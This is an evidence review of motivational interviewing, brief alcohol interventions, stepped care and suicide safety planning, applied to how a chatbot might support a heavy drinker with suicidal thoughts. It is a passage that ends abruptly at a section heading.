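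Miller's first account of motivational interviewing, published in 1983, grew out of his notes on demonstrations in Norway, where young psychologists kept stopping him to ask why he had said what he did. Its central rule is that the client, not the counsellor, should voice the arguments for change. Most people who drink heavily have reasons to carry on and reasons to cut down. If a counsellor argues for cutting down, the client tends to respond by defending his drinking. According to the 2026 article *Behavior change*, when advisers overlook these mixed feelings, people experience even well-meant advice as an attack on their freedom to choose.

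The conversation usually opens with a question that Neil cannot answer with yes or no, such as what he has noticed since he started drinking every night. The counsellor then reflects, restating what Neil has said and sometimes adding a guess at what lies behind it. A wrong guess does little harm, because Neil can correct it and will often explain himself better in doing so.

So far this is ordinary good listening. The method differs in that the counsellor listens for change talk, which is anything Neil says in favour of drinking less, such as that he wants to, that he could, or that he is sick of being late for work. When Neil says something like this, the counsellor asks him to say more. When he defends his drinking, which counsellors call sustain talk, the counsellor responds with understanding and doesn't argue.

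Before giving information, the counsellor asks whether Neil would like to hear it. The counsellor then tells him briefly and asks what he makes of it, because the same fact about liver damage may frighten one drinker and reassure another who expected worse. But a chatbot should include the warning about seizures in its first answer even if Neil has not agreed to hear it, since he might close the conversation before a second answer.

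If Neil moves towards a decision, he and the counsellor plan a step he is willing to take. If he pushes back, the counsellor should treat that as a signal to adjust, according to NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing*, an entry in an American registry of treatment programmes.

Here is how a chatbot might answer the same four remarks in each style.

| Neil's remark | Motivational reply | Confrontational reply |
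| --- | --- | --- |
| He drinks most of a bottle of vodka a night and wants to know what it is doing to his liver | Answers the question, warns about seizures, then asks: "What made you wonder about it tonight?" | "You're destroying it. You have a serious alcohol problem and you need to see a doctor." |
| It's the only way he gets to sleep | "So the vodka is doing a job for you. How are the mornings?" | "Alcohol ruins your sleep. That's an excuse." |
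| The mornings are rough, and he has been late for work twice this month | "You don't like being late. Would it help to hear what usually happens to people's sleep when they cut down?" | "Carry on like this and you'll lose your job." |
| He supposes he could skip a night | "You'd like a night off. At your level a sudden gap can be dangerous, so an alcohol service could help you plan it. How does that sound?" | "One night won't fix this. You have to stop." |

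Most of the confrontational replies are true or nearly true. But each invites Neil to explain why the vodka isn't really a problem, and the last could put him in hospital because it tells him to stop without telling him how to do so safely. The motivational chatbot also gives advice, but it waits until he has said something the advice can build on, unless waiting would be unsafe.

### Does confrontation make people drink?

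Miller, Benefield and Tonigan compared the two styles directly in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993). They offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up, in which a counsellor went over the results of a drinking assessment. They randomly assigned the drinkers to immediate feedback in either a confrontational or a client-centred style, or to a waiting list. The same counsellors delivered both styles, so differences between counsellors cannot explain the results.

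Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down a year later, and people who had the check-up immediately cut down more than those who had to wait for it. The two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, but Miller and Rose report that clients in the client-centred group voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as the other group. The researchers also coded the counsellors' behaviour from audiotapes and found one behaviour that predicted drinking. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = .65).

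A correlation of .65 means that confrontation and later drinking shared about 42% of their variation, which is a large share for psychotherapy research, but it is weak evidence that confronting people makes them drink. The researchers randomly assigned clients to a counselling style, but not to an amount of confrontation. A counsellor may well confront a client more because the client is drinking heavily, playing it down and refusing to change, and such a client would probably drink more over the next year whoever counselled him. The researchers also coded several behaviours, and a correlation that stands out among several in a small sample tends to be an overestimate. Even if all 42 clients were included, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly .43 to .80.

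The comparison of styles avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to a style. But with about 14 people in each group, the trial could have missed all but a very large difference in drinking. The null result therefore doesn't show that confrontation is harmless.

The evidence that confrontation produces resistance is better, because it comes from the random assignment itself. It also fits an earlier study that Miller and Rose cite, Patterson and Forgatch (1985), in which clients' resistance rose and fell as clinicians switched between directing and reflecting within the same session. An operator can act on this evidence without knowing how confrontation affects drinking a year later. If Neil gets irritated, he can leave more easily than a counsellor's client can, by putting down his phone, and he may not come back at 12:40 to say that nothing is going to get better.

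### Talk or empathy

Miller and Rose offer two explanations of how the method works. The technical hypothesis is that the counsellor's techniques lead clients to talk about change, and that this talk helps them change. The relational hypothesis is that the counsellor's empathy and respect help by themselves, because people who feel safe can look honestly at what they are doing. Both could be true, but they suggest different things for a chatbot developer to work on.

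*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested both hypotheses by pooling 36 studies in which researchers had coded recordings of sessions with a total of 3,025 people. Magill's group had earlier pooled 12 studies and found support for five of the seven links it examined in the technical hypothesis.

Clients produced more change talk when counsellors used more of the recommended skills (r = .55), but they also produced more sustain talk (r = .40), partly because longer sessions contain more of everything. Magill and colleagues therefore also looked at proportions. Counsellors who made a larger share of recommended moves had clients with a larger share of change talk (r = .11), which was associated with a drop in risky behaviour afterwards (r = −.16). These results weakly support the technical hypothesis. If both links were causal, multiplying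 them would give roughly .02 for the whole path from the counsellor's technique through the client's words to the client's behaviour.

On its own, the amount of change talk did not predict outcomes, but people who produced more sustain talk did worse (r = .19). A chatbot may therefore help Neil more by not provoking him into defending his drinking than by coaxing hopeful statements out of him. Causation is uncertain here too, since people who defend their drinking may do so because they already intend to continue.

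Contrary to the relational hypothesis, neither empathy nor the general spirit of the method predicted outcomes. This conflicts with Miller's original finding, but it may have more to do with who was in the studies. The counsellors averaged above 4 out of 5 on both measures, and the effect of empathy is hard to detect when nearly everyone has it. Magill and colleagues recommend testing the hypothesis in ordinary practice, where counsellors presumably vary more.

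Miller and Rose discuss two trials with different results. In one, moderately severe problem drinkers cut their heavy drinking more after motivational treatment than after non-directive counselling, which suggests that motivational techniques add something beyond listening. In the other, counsellors used motivational techniques, apparently in a more authoritarian manner, and drinking did not change.

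What clients say may also reflect a decision rather than cause it. Miller and Rose doubt that chanting "I will change" a hundred times would help anybody much. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein analysed recordings of sessions with drug users and found that commitment that grew stronger during the session predicted abstinence over the next year, while the frequency of change talk was of little predictive use. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, likewise concluded that some kinds of change talk and sustain talk predict outcomes better than others.

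Amrhein's recordings also showed that, among clients who did badly, commitment fell when the therapist presented their test results and again at the end of the session, when the therapist asked them to commit to a plan. The treatment manual, which Miller had written, required therapists to complete both steps in a single session whether or not the client was ready. A chatbot that responds to every mention of heavy drinking with the same sequence of a question, facts, a plan and a helpline number would repeat that mistake with many people.

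### A small effect that fades

The Cochrane review *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol* (2023) pooled 93 randomised trials with 22,776 people who used alcohol, drugs or both. It reported results as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of individual results so that trials using different drinking scales can be combined. A difference of 0.48 means that the average person in the motivational interviewing group does better than about 68% of the comparison group. At a difference of 0.12, that figure is about 55%, and 50% would mean no effect.

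| Motivational interviewing compared with | Just after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* |
| Assessment and feedback | not measured | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* |

Positive numbers favour motivational interviewing, and an asterisk marks a result that is statistically compatible with no difference.

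The 0.48 is the most encouraging result, but it is also one of the least certain. It comes from six trials with 471 people, and its confidence interval runs from 0.07, which is almost no effect, to 0.89. Cochrane judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect and had moderate confidence in the evidence at best. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* (Frost, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 104 existing reviews on behaviours ranging from smoking to tooth-brushing. It graded 128 of 155 pooled comparisons as low or very low quality. It found moderate-quality evidence of a small benefit, mostly within six months, in 11 comparisons, including those for binge drinking and the amount people drank.

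The row for usual treatment is the most relevant to an operator. In these trials, usual treatment meant giving people their screening results, advising them to stop and handing them educational material. A competent chatbot would write something similar in answer to Neil's question, so a motivational style might add very little. Very weak evidence suggests that usual treatment did slightly better just after the intervention.

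This is less damaging than it looks, because the principle of the least restrictive alternative only requires the milder method to work about as well as the more restrictive one. The evidence is too weak to show that the two methods are equally effective, but it gives no reason to think an operator loses much by leaving the argument to Neil.

A mild step can make a later one work better. Miller and Rose describe three trials in which some people entering addiction treatment had a single motivational session first. Three to six months later, their rate of total abstinence was double that of people who had the same treatment without the session. Miller or his university produced all three trials, so independent trials would be stronger evidence. Miller also designed a check-up to get drinkers into treatment. It didn't do that, but they drank less. Similarly, a chatbot that names an alcohol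 service may do a user some good even if they never contact it.

### Advice nobody asked for

A chatbot can quickly produce a decent reflection of what a user has said, but holding back advice seems to be harder. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models in three-turn conversations about troubles such as grief, trauma and loneliness. One AI model played the user and others scored the replies. The scenarios covered emotional support in general and were not built around suicidal crises. Among the leading models, the weakest behaviour was restraint with advice when the user wanted somebody to listen, which averaged 8.28 out of 10, compared with 9.60 for handling safety.

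A score of 8.28 is not alarming, and the AI judges' scores correlated only loosely (about .40) with people's own ratings of real support conversations. The more worrying result is that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on restraint than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, and gave unsolicited advice almost twice as often. Its average across all nine behaviours fell by only 0.32, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the change. GPT-5.4, a later version, regained most of the loss.

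When Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to reflect and validate, and to give advice only if the user asked, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points, to 9.32. Scores given by two AI judges from other companies also rose, but by less than half as much. GPT-5 was evidently capable of more restraint than it showed by default.

That instruction would not suit Neil at 11:40, because he has asked a factual question and a model that only listened would tell him nothing about his liver or about seizures. An operator that wants motivational interviewing has to test both whether the model lectures people who want a listener and whether it withholds facts from people who need them.

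A developer that tells a model in its system prompt to use motivational interviewing should also test transcripts, because the instruction is little evidence that the model follows the method. Miller and Rose report that clinicians left a workshop convinced that they had learned motivational interviewing, but recordings of their work showed only modest changes, and their clients talked no differently from before. The clinicians' opinions of their own skill were unrelated to trained raters' scores. Clinicians improved when they got feedback on recorded sessions and coaching afterwards.

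### From a chatbot to another person

Suppose the chatbot asks Neil at 12:40 whether he is thinking of suicide, and he says he sometimes is. The change under discussion then shifts from vodka to whether he will tell somebody.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians and advocates. Many of the users mainly wanted to vent. About a third had nobody available at the time, a third feared that people would judge them, and a quarter did not want to be a burden.

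Afterwards, 60% took a step that crisis research supports. About 22% tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated at hearing the same suggestion repeatedly and went to sleep.

Ajmani and colleagues recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, asked each person for their most memorable experience, and had no comparison group, so some of the 60% might have rung a friend without any chatbot. Only four people said active suicidal thoughts drove them to the chatbot, and nobody whose crisis ended in death could answer the survey. A sample of 53 people is also too small to show that recommending a helpline never works. The accounts are more useful for showing that somebody might ignore a helpline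 number because they have already seen it and aren't ready to use it.

Ajmani and colleagues propose "bridge conversations", which prepare a person to contact somebody instead of just telling them to. They suggest that future work on these conversations could draw on motivational interviewing. With Neil, the chatbot would still give the helpline number, then ask who has helped him before, what puts him off ringing that person, and what he might say first. If he names his sister and says that she has enough to deal with, the chatbot could reflect that he doesn't want to worry her, and ask what she would want him to do.

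A person may avoid seeking help because they fear what it will lead to. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a controlled trial of training helpline counsellors in motivational interviewing, gives the example of someone who is afraid of being put in hospital against his will. A chatbot can ask Neil whether that worries him, but it must then tell him truthfully what the helpline and its own operator might do, even if that makes him less likely to ring.

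Preparing someone takes time, and Ajmani and colleagues accept that a bridge conversation may be wrong when a person needs immediate help. At 1:15, with the means in the flat, Neil may not have time for one.

None of this establishes that motivational interviewing works when a chatbot delivers it. Cochrane's trials tested individual, face-to-face counselling, Huang and colleagues measured simulated conversations, and Ajmani and colleagues relied on memory. Developers are working on digital versions. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, a 2026 qualitative study, informs the design of one for smokers. A convincing trial would randomly assign drinkers to a motivational chatbot or to one that just answers their questions well, then measure their drinking months later. Counting change talk in the transcripts would be much cheaper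 but, judging by Magill's figures, a poor substitute.

### Steering, politely

Neil asked about his liver, and the chatbot is now drawing out his reasons to drink less, a goal he did not set. Critics are right to call this steering, and people who write about the method mostly don't deny it. *Realist-informed review of motivational interviewing for adolescent health behaviors* calls it "a directed therapy", but one that respects people's ability to decide for themselves. *Evidence for motivational interviewing in educational settings among medical schools* calls the conventional form directive. Miller and Rose describe reinforcing some of a client's remarks and not others, and the trial comparing the method with non-directive counselling suggests that steering is part of why it works.

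Choosing which of Neil's own words he hears again needs a better defence than that every reply influences people somehow. Giving him a helpline number also influences him, but doesn't involve that selection. A better defence is that he can see what the chatbot is doing and refuse. Szmukler and Appelbaum rank persuasion lowest among the pressures put on patients because it appeals to their reason. A motivational conversation counts as persuasion as long as the reasons are really Neil's. It no longer does if the chatbot changes "a bit worried" to "terrified", or leaves out, without telling him, everything he said about how the vodka helps him sleep.

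One way to check whether the chatbot is manipulating Neil is to have it tell him that it is asking because it's concerned about how much he drinks, and that it would like to know whether he is too. If the conversation would break down once he knew that, the chatbot was manipulating him.

Psychologists have long studied the phrase "but you are free to accept or refuse" as a way to get people to agree to requests, such as giving a stranger change for the bus. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.44. In the seven studies with a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. So the phrase may not persuade people, and a chatbot should use it only because it is true. If declining a suggestion would raise a user's risk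 score and send the conversation to a reviewer, telling the user "it's entirely up to you" would be a lie.

How strongly a chatbot may favor one answer also depends on the subject. If Neil is talking about suicide, it can openly favor his staying alive. If he is talking about drinking, it can lean a little toward his drinking less, since he brought up his liver, but if he thinks it over and says he would rather keep drinking, the chatbot should accept that and answer his next question. If he asks whether to leave his job or his wife, it can use the same open questions and reflections, but it should give both sides equal time because the operator should not prefer either answer.

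A model could use the same skills just as well to keep Neil in the chat or sell him a subscription, especially if it remembers what he has confided over months. An operator could publish a short list of the subjects on which its model is allowed to try to influence users, and exclude anything the company makes money from.

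## Trials of whether stronger steps do more than weaker ones

An escalation ladder only makes sense if its higher steps achieve something the lower ones don't. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for drinking, in trials of brief interventions, which are structured conversations about a risky habit that usually last five to thirty minutes. They have tested it less often for suicide risk, where a person can die before a stronger step is tried.

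The trials mostly varied how much effort went into a step, such as the number of minutes or sessions, and hardly varied how intrusive it was. A drinker can ignore twenty minutes of counselling as freely as a leaflet, and no trial tested a step like sending police to someone's home. The results therefore apply to the lower part of the ladder, where the person can still refuse.

### A leaflet, five minutes or twenty

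The Screening and Intervention Programme for Sensible drinking (SIPS) tested three interventions in English general practices, emergency departments and probation offices. In the lightest, which took under a minute, staff told people that they were drinking above safe levels and handed them a leaflet about alcohol. A second group also got five minutes of structured advice, which included tips for cutting down and a graph showing that they drank more than most people. A third group got the leaflet, the advice and an appointment for twenty minutes of counselling based on motivational interviewing.

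The general-practice trial, *Effectiveness of screening and brief alcohol intervention in primary care (SIPS trial)* (Kaner, Bland and colleagues, 2013), randomly assigned whole practices to one of the three steps, so that a nurse trained in counselling could not give some of it to patients who were meant to get only a leaflet. Staff screened patients who had come in about something else, and 756 risky drinkers took part. The main measure was AUDIT, a ten-question test scored from 0 to 40, on which 8 or more indicates risky drinking.

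In *Screening and brief alcohol intervention in routine primary care in the UK*, Kaner, Drummond and colleagues (2012) reported one-year results for 752 patients. Risky drinking had fallen by 17.3% in the leaflet group, 12.7% in the advice group and 19.6% in the counselling group, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

The table shows the odds ratios for dropping below 8 on AUDIT, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio above 1 favours the stronger intervention over the leaflet, and 1 means no difference.

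| Setting and time | Five minutes of advice | Twenty minutes of counselling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General practice, 6 months | 0.85 (0.52 to 1.39) | 0.78 (0.48 to 1.25) |
| General practice, 12 months | 0.91 (0.53 to 1.56) | 0.99 (0.60 to 1.62) |
| Emergency departments, 6 months | 1.1 (0.3 to 3.7) | 1.2 (0.3 to 4.9) |
| Emergency departments, 12 months | 1.0 (0.4 to 2.5) | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.6) |

The general-practice intervals are narrow enough to be informative. If a third of the leaflet group were drinking at low risk after six months, the most favourable value in the interval for counselling would put the counselling group at about 38%. So the trial could have missed a gain of five percentage points, but probably not the 13-point gain it was designed to detect.

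At six months, 45% of the counselling group said they were trying to cut down on drinking, compared with 32% of the leaflet group, and they were also slightly happier with the clinician. But they were no more likely to have stopped drinking at risky levels. An operator that judged its chatbot by how many users said they meant to drink less would have chosen counselling, even though it did not measurably reduce risky drinking more than the leaflet did.

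The emergency-department trial does not show that stronger steps do more. Drummond, Deluca and colleagues (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Alcohol Screening and Brief Intervention in Emergency Departments*, recruited 1,204 patients in nine departments. After six months, 27.6% of the leaflet group, 34.5% of the advice group and 39.5% of the counselling group were below the threshold for risky drinking. But 14.9%, 24.5% and 27.2% had been below it on the full test at the outset, so the gains were about 13, 10 and 12 points. These figures are rough because more than a quarter of the patients had dropped out by then. With only three departments per intervention, the confidence intervals are also wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

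*A randomized controlled trial of different methods of alcohol screening* (Newbury-Birch, Kaner and colleagues, 2012) reports that 227 probation officers in 20 offices took part in the probation trial. The final report, *Alcohol screening and brief interventions for offenders in the probation setting* (Newbury-Birch, Coulton and colleagues, 2014), again found that neither advice nor counselling reduced risky drinking more than feedback and a leaflet did. It left open whether the stronger interventions reduce reoffending. A 2022 review of alcohol interventions in the criminal justice system, *A Rapid Systematic Review of Worldwide Alcohol Use Disorders*, rated this trial at low risk of bias.

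Staff gave the five minutes of advice on the spot, so nearly everyone received it. Counselling usually meant coming back another day, and only 57% of the general-practice patients and 50% of the emergency patients assigned to it attended. The researchers still found no difference when they looked only at people who had received the intervention they were assigned. That analysis is weaker, though, because people who keep an appointment about their drinking may differ from people who don't.

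### Did the leaflet work, or did nothing work?

Kaner and colleagues concluded that simple feedback and written information may be the best approach for most risky drinkers in general practice. The physician Richard Saitz used the same numbers in *Alcohol Screening and Brief Intervention Not Effective in Clinical Practice* to conclude that screening and brief intervention are hard to carry out and ineffective in general practices.

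The trial cannot settle this because it had no untreated group. The researchers thought it would be unethical to find risky drinkers and then give them nothing. There are at least two other possible explanations for why everyone improved. People asked about their drinking during an unusually heavy month tend to report less later, whatever the nurse does, an effect called regression to the mean. Answering detailed questions about drinking may also make people drink less. Kaner and colleagues kept their questionnaire short for this reason, and they doubted that regression explained much, since most patients' scores were not extreme.

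Trials with an untreated or lightly treated group suggest that a brief conversation reduces drinking. Kaner and colleagues cite an earlier Cochrane review of 29 trials, in which people who had a brief intervention were drinking 38 grams of alcohol (between four and five UK units) a week less than the comparison groups after a year. The 2018 update of that review, *Effectiveness of brief alcohol interventions in primary care populations* (Kaner, Beyer and colleagues), included 69 trials and found a difference of about 20 grams a week, a little more than one double vodka. It also concluded that longer counselling probably adds little.

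An American trial by Gail D'Onofrio and colleagues found the same pattern within one emergency department. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* (Gordon, Bertholet and colleagues, 2013) reports that 889 risky drinkers received either standard care, a conversation that typically took seven minutes, or the conversation and a follow-up phone call. Those who had the conversation cut their drinking more than those who had standard care and were less likely to drive after drinking, but the phone call added no further benefit.

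More effort can even coincide with worse results. Gordon and colleagues also describe a trial in 77 general practices. Some got letters for patients plus staff training, reminder cards and visits from a facilitator, while the others got only the letters. Two years later, 47% of the risky drinkers in the letters-only practices had cut down to a low-risk level, compared with 36% in the practices with the whole package. Staff took part half-heartedly, and only half of the practices assigned to the package met the minimum requirements, so the result may be due more to doctors' reluctance than to the package itself.

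### Length and content

SIPS compared interventions lasting five and twenty minutes, but perhaps it should have compared what people said in them. McCambridge (2013), in *Brief intervention content matters*, pointed out that the leaflet and the five minutes of advice both covered the health risks, the number of units in a drink and the recommended limits. The advice added some tips and was given by a person. It isn't surprising when interventions with nearly the same content have nearly the same effect.

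The counselling differed in content, but it drew on motivational interviewing without requiring practitioners to be proficient in it. McCambridge suspected that counselling diluted in this way may help too little for a trial to detect. He had been an investigator on a separate British trial, PRE-EMPT, which trained general practitioners and nurses to talk about diet, smoking, exercise and alcohol. Their patients did not drink less than the patients of colleagues still waiting for the training.

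McCambridge and Rollnick (2013), in *Should brief interventions in primary care address alcohol problems more strongly?*, wrote that standard advice concentrates on how much people drink and leaves out the problems their drinking causes. One of their invented patients, John, gets mild panic attacks in traffic. He sometimes drinks to calm his nerves before taking the bus home, then keeps drinking all evening. A graph showing that he drinks more than other men doesn't address the panic attacks. Similarly, if Neil tells a chatbot that vodka is the only way he gets to sleep, a twenty-minute explanation of alcohol units is a longer step but not a stronger one, because it doesn't address his trouble sleeping.

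This argument explains the results well, but McCambridge offers it as a reason for more research and acknowledges that nobody has established which content works. It is also hard to disprove, because a defender of counselling can always say that the counsellors in a disappointing trial did it badly. That defence is somewhat less convincing here, because the SIPS investigators tested their general-practice counsellors beforehand and used only those who met a set standard. However, they did not monitor the actual sessions.

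### Climbing one step at a time

People in SIPS stayed on the step they were assigned, whereas a ladder gives the heavier step only to people for whom the lighter one has failed. Doctors call this stepped care. *AESOPS* (Watson, Crosby and colleagues, 2013), a British trial, tested it by randomly assigning 529 risky drinkers aged 55 or over to five minutes of advice from a nurse or to a ladder with three steps.

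Everyone on the ladder began with twenty minutes of counselling. Four weeks after they joined the trial, a nurse rang to ask how much they had been drinking, and referred those still drinking at risky levels to a therapist for three longer sessions. The nurse rang again four weeks after the last session, and anyone still drinking too much qualified for a specialist alcohol service, which could offer anything from group therapy to detoxification.

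| Step | People who qualified | People who took it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes of counselling with a nurse | 266 | 265 |
| Three 40-minute sessions with a therapist | 146 | 41, of whom 15 went to all three |
| Specialist alcohol service | 21 | 8 accepted a referral and at least 5 completed treatment |

Average drinking in the stepped group fell from 3.38 drinks a day (one drink is one UK unit) to 2.45 after six months and was 2.56 after a year. In the group that had five minutes of advice, it fell from 3.41 to 2.81 and then 2.49. The stepped group's small advantage at six months could have been chance, and it had disappeared by twelve months. After adjustment, the stepped group was drinking 1.025 times as much as the advice group, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.12, so at best it was drinking about 6% less.

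In a promising earlier pilot, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of a stepped care intervention*, Drummond, Coulton and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 112 men in South Wales to either five minutes with a nurse or a ladder similar to the one in AESOPS, with four 50-minute sessions as its middle step. After six months, the stepped group had cut down their drinking more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The advantage did not reappear in AESOPS, which had nearly five times as many people.

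Over twelve months, the average person in the AESOPS stepped group cost health and social services £194 less than a person who had five minutes of advice, and gained 0.0117 of a quality-adjusted life-year, or roughly four days in full health. Watson and colleagues estimated a chance of about 93% that stepped care was good value, based on what the National Health Service is usually willing to pay for a year in good health. Coulton, Bland and colleagues (2017) came to the same view in the journal report of the trial, *Effectiveness and Cost-effectiveness of Opportunistic Screening and Stepped-care Interventions*.

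Both differences are statistically compatible with zero. When Watson and colleagues left out a few people with extreme costs, stepped care stopped saving money and cost £4,224 for each healthy year gained, which is still cheap. But the stepped group didn't drink less or have clearly fewer alcohol problems, so it is hard to say what could have produced the savings, and they are not a good reason for an operator to build a ladder.

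For many participants, AESOPS tested the offer of a heavier step rather than the step itself. Nearly three quarters of those referred to a therapist never saw one, either because they declined or because nobody could reach them. Watson and colleagues suggest that some did not accept that their drinking was harming them, and that others had already cut down as much as they wanted to. Many of the people a clinic would count as dropouts were exercising their autonomy by declining, and the trial gives no reason to think that pressing them harder would have helped.

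Kaner and colleagues suggested stepping up care for patients who don't respond to the light step or who ask for more support. AESOPS used only the first trigger, so the nurse referred people based on how much they drank, whether or not they wanted a referral. An operator can treat the two triggers differently. If Neil asks for more help with his drinking, the chatbot should immediately offer whatever it has. If he is still drinking but hasn't asked for more help, it can mention the option without pressing him.

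In SIPS and AESOPS, people almost always accepted help that was available in the same visit, but often missed help that required another one. A chatbot has an advantage here because it can move from answering Neil's question about his liver to a longer conversation without an appointment. Getting him to a service outside the chat is harder. McCambridge and Rollnick recall two trials in a Boston emergency room some fifty years earlier, in which about 70% of alcohol-dependent patients given a special referral went on to attend treatment, compared with about 5% of those given usual care.

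### Drinkers the trials left out

Neil would have been unusual in most of these trials. A 70-centilitre bottle of vodka contains about 28 UK units, so drinking most of one every night means more than 20. The average person in AESOPS drank 3.4, and the heaviest drinkers it recorded were listed at 8.57. Only 8% had an AUDIT score that suggested possible dependence. In the general-practice trial, the average score was 12.7, and many patients were just above the cutoff.

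SIPS also excluded people who were grossly intoxicated, had a serious mental health problem or were already looking for help. Emergency staff turned away 106 people because they were too drunk, 120 because of their mental health and 564 because they were not alert enough to take part. These exclusions were sensible, since people in that state cannot properly consent to a trial. But a chatbot does not screen its users this way, and someone who writes to it late at night may meet several of the exclusion criteria.

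According to McCambridge and Rollnick, the evidence that brief interventions help people with alcohol problems is much weaker than the evidence that they reduce drinking a little, and there is no good evidence for dependent drinkers. They add that motivational treatment seems to work as well for people with severe problems as for others. So the finding that twenty minutes adds nothing to a leaflet should not be used to deny Neil a longer conversation or a referral to an alcohol service.

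### When a failed step can be fatal

AESOPS allowed four weeks to see whether a step had worked, but clinicians cannot wait that long with a suicidal patient. The main studies of suicide risk therefore gave people several kinds of help at once instead of adding each one only after the last had failed.

Much of this research concerns the safety plan, a short document that a person writes with a clinician. It lists warning signs of a crisis, things the person can do alone to cope, people and places that offer distraction, friends or relatives to ask for help, professionals and crisis lines to contact, and ways to keep the means of suicide out of reach. It is a small escalation ladder, except that the person at risk writes the steps and decides when to move to the next one. Clinicians tell people they can go straight to the crisis line if the earlier steps won't be enough.

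In *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (2018), Stanley, Brown and colleagues studied suicidal patients who went to emergency departments. At five departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, patients made a safety plan, and staff phoned them at least twice after they went home, starting within 72 hours. Four similar departments provided usual care. Over the next six months, 36 of 1,186 patients who got the plan and calls (3.0%) showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 24 of 454 who got usual care (5.3%). Patients who got the plan and calls had about 44% lower odds of suicidal behaviour and about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

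If the plan and calls caused the difference, they prevented suicidal behaviour in about one in every 44 patients, a large effect for a conversation and a few phone calls. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients or hospitals, so the five departments may have differed from the other four in ways that affected the result. The result is also fragile, because two fewer cases among the usual-care patients would have made the difference statistically insignificant. Nearly nine in ten patients were men, and all had gone home rather than being admitted. The study also could not separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls.

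*Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reports on ED-SAFE, a study in eight American emergency departments that included a middle option. The departments first gave 497 suicidal patients usual care. For the middle option, they introduced universal screening for suicide risk and enrolled another 377 patients. In the last phase, 502 patients had the screening plus a further risk assessment by a doctor, a safety plan to fill in and phone calls over the following year. Staff could also call a relative or friend who was willing to take part.

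| Phase of ED-SAFE | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual care | 497 | 22.9% |
| Screening | 377 | 21.5% |
| Screening, safety plan and calls | 502 | 18.3% |

Screening alone made no significant difference. With the plan and calls, the proportion who attempted suicide was about a fifth lower than under usual care, and the total number of attempts was about 30% lower. A simple comparison of the proportions gives a risk ratio of 0.80, with a confidence interval of about 0.63 to 1.02, which just includes no effect. The phases ran one after another, so other changes in those departments over the three years could also have contributed.

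A classifier that spots suicidal messages is a screening tool. The ED-SAFE screening result suggests that making an operator's classifier more accurate will save few lives unless something useful happens after it detects a message. A hospital's usual care also includes a doctor and a nurse in the room, so a chatbot that detects a crisis and displays a banner provides less support than usual care does.

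### Later tests of safety planning

The follow-up trial, ED-SAFE 2, had a stronger design. Researchers helped eight departments improve both screening and safety planning, and randomly chose the order in which the departments started. *Effect of an Emergency Department Process Improvement Package on Suicide Prevention* (Boudreaux, Larkin and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of patients who died by suicide or needed urgent care for suicidal thoughts or behaviour within six months. It was 21% before the changes, 22% while the departments were making them and 15% afterwards.

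The fall in events is encouraging, and it suggests that staff need time to learn to do this well. But nearly all of the events were hospital visits, with only nine deaths among 2,761 patients. A hospital visit can mean that a safety plan failed, or that someone followed its last step and went for help. Fewer visits are therefore good news only if people were having fewer crises, rather than going through them alone.

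A small randomised trial came closer to isolating the effect of the conversation's content. *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk in U.S. Army Soldiers* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2017) compared a plan much like a safety plan with a contract for safety, in which the person promises not to attempt suicide. Over the next six months, three of the 65 soldiers who made a plan attempted suicide, compared with five of the 32 who made the promise. Eight attempts are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. Still, both steps were short and equally voluntary, and the plan, which told soldiers what to do, did better than the promise. A chatbot that begs Neil to promise he will be there in the morning is using a contract for safety, the step that did worse in this trial.

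Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) combined six studies with 3,536 people in *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*. People who had a plan were 43% less likely to show suicidal behaviour, with a confidence interval from about 20% to 59%. The plans had no clear effect on suicidal thoughts, which makes sense, since a plan helps someone get through a crisis but does little about its causes. The review is only partly independent evidence because it included the veterans' study.

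### Starting mild without doing little

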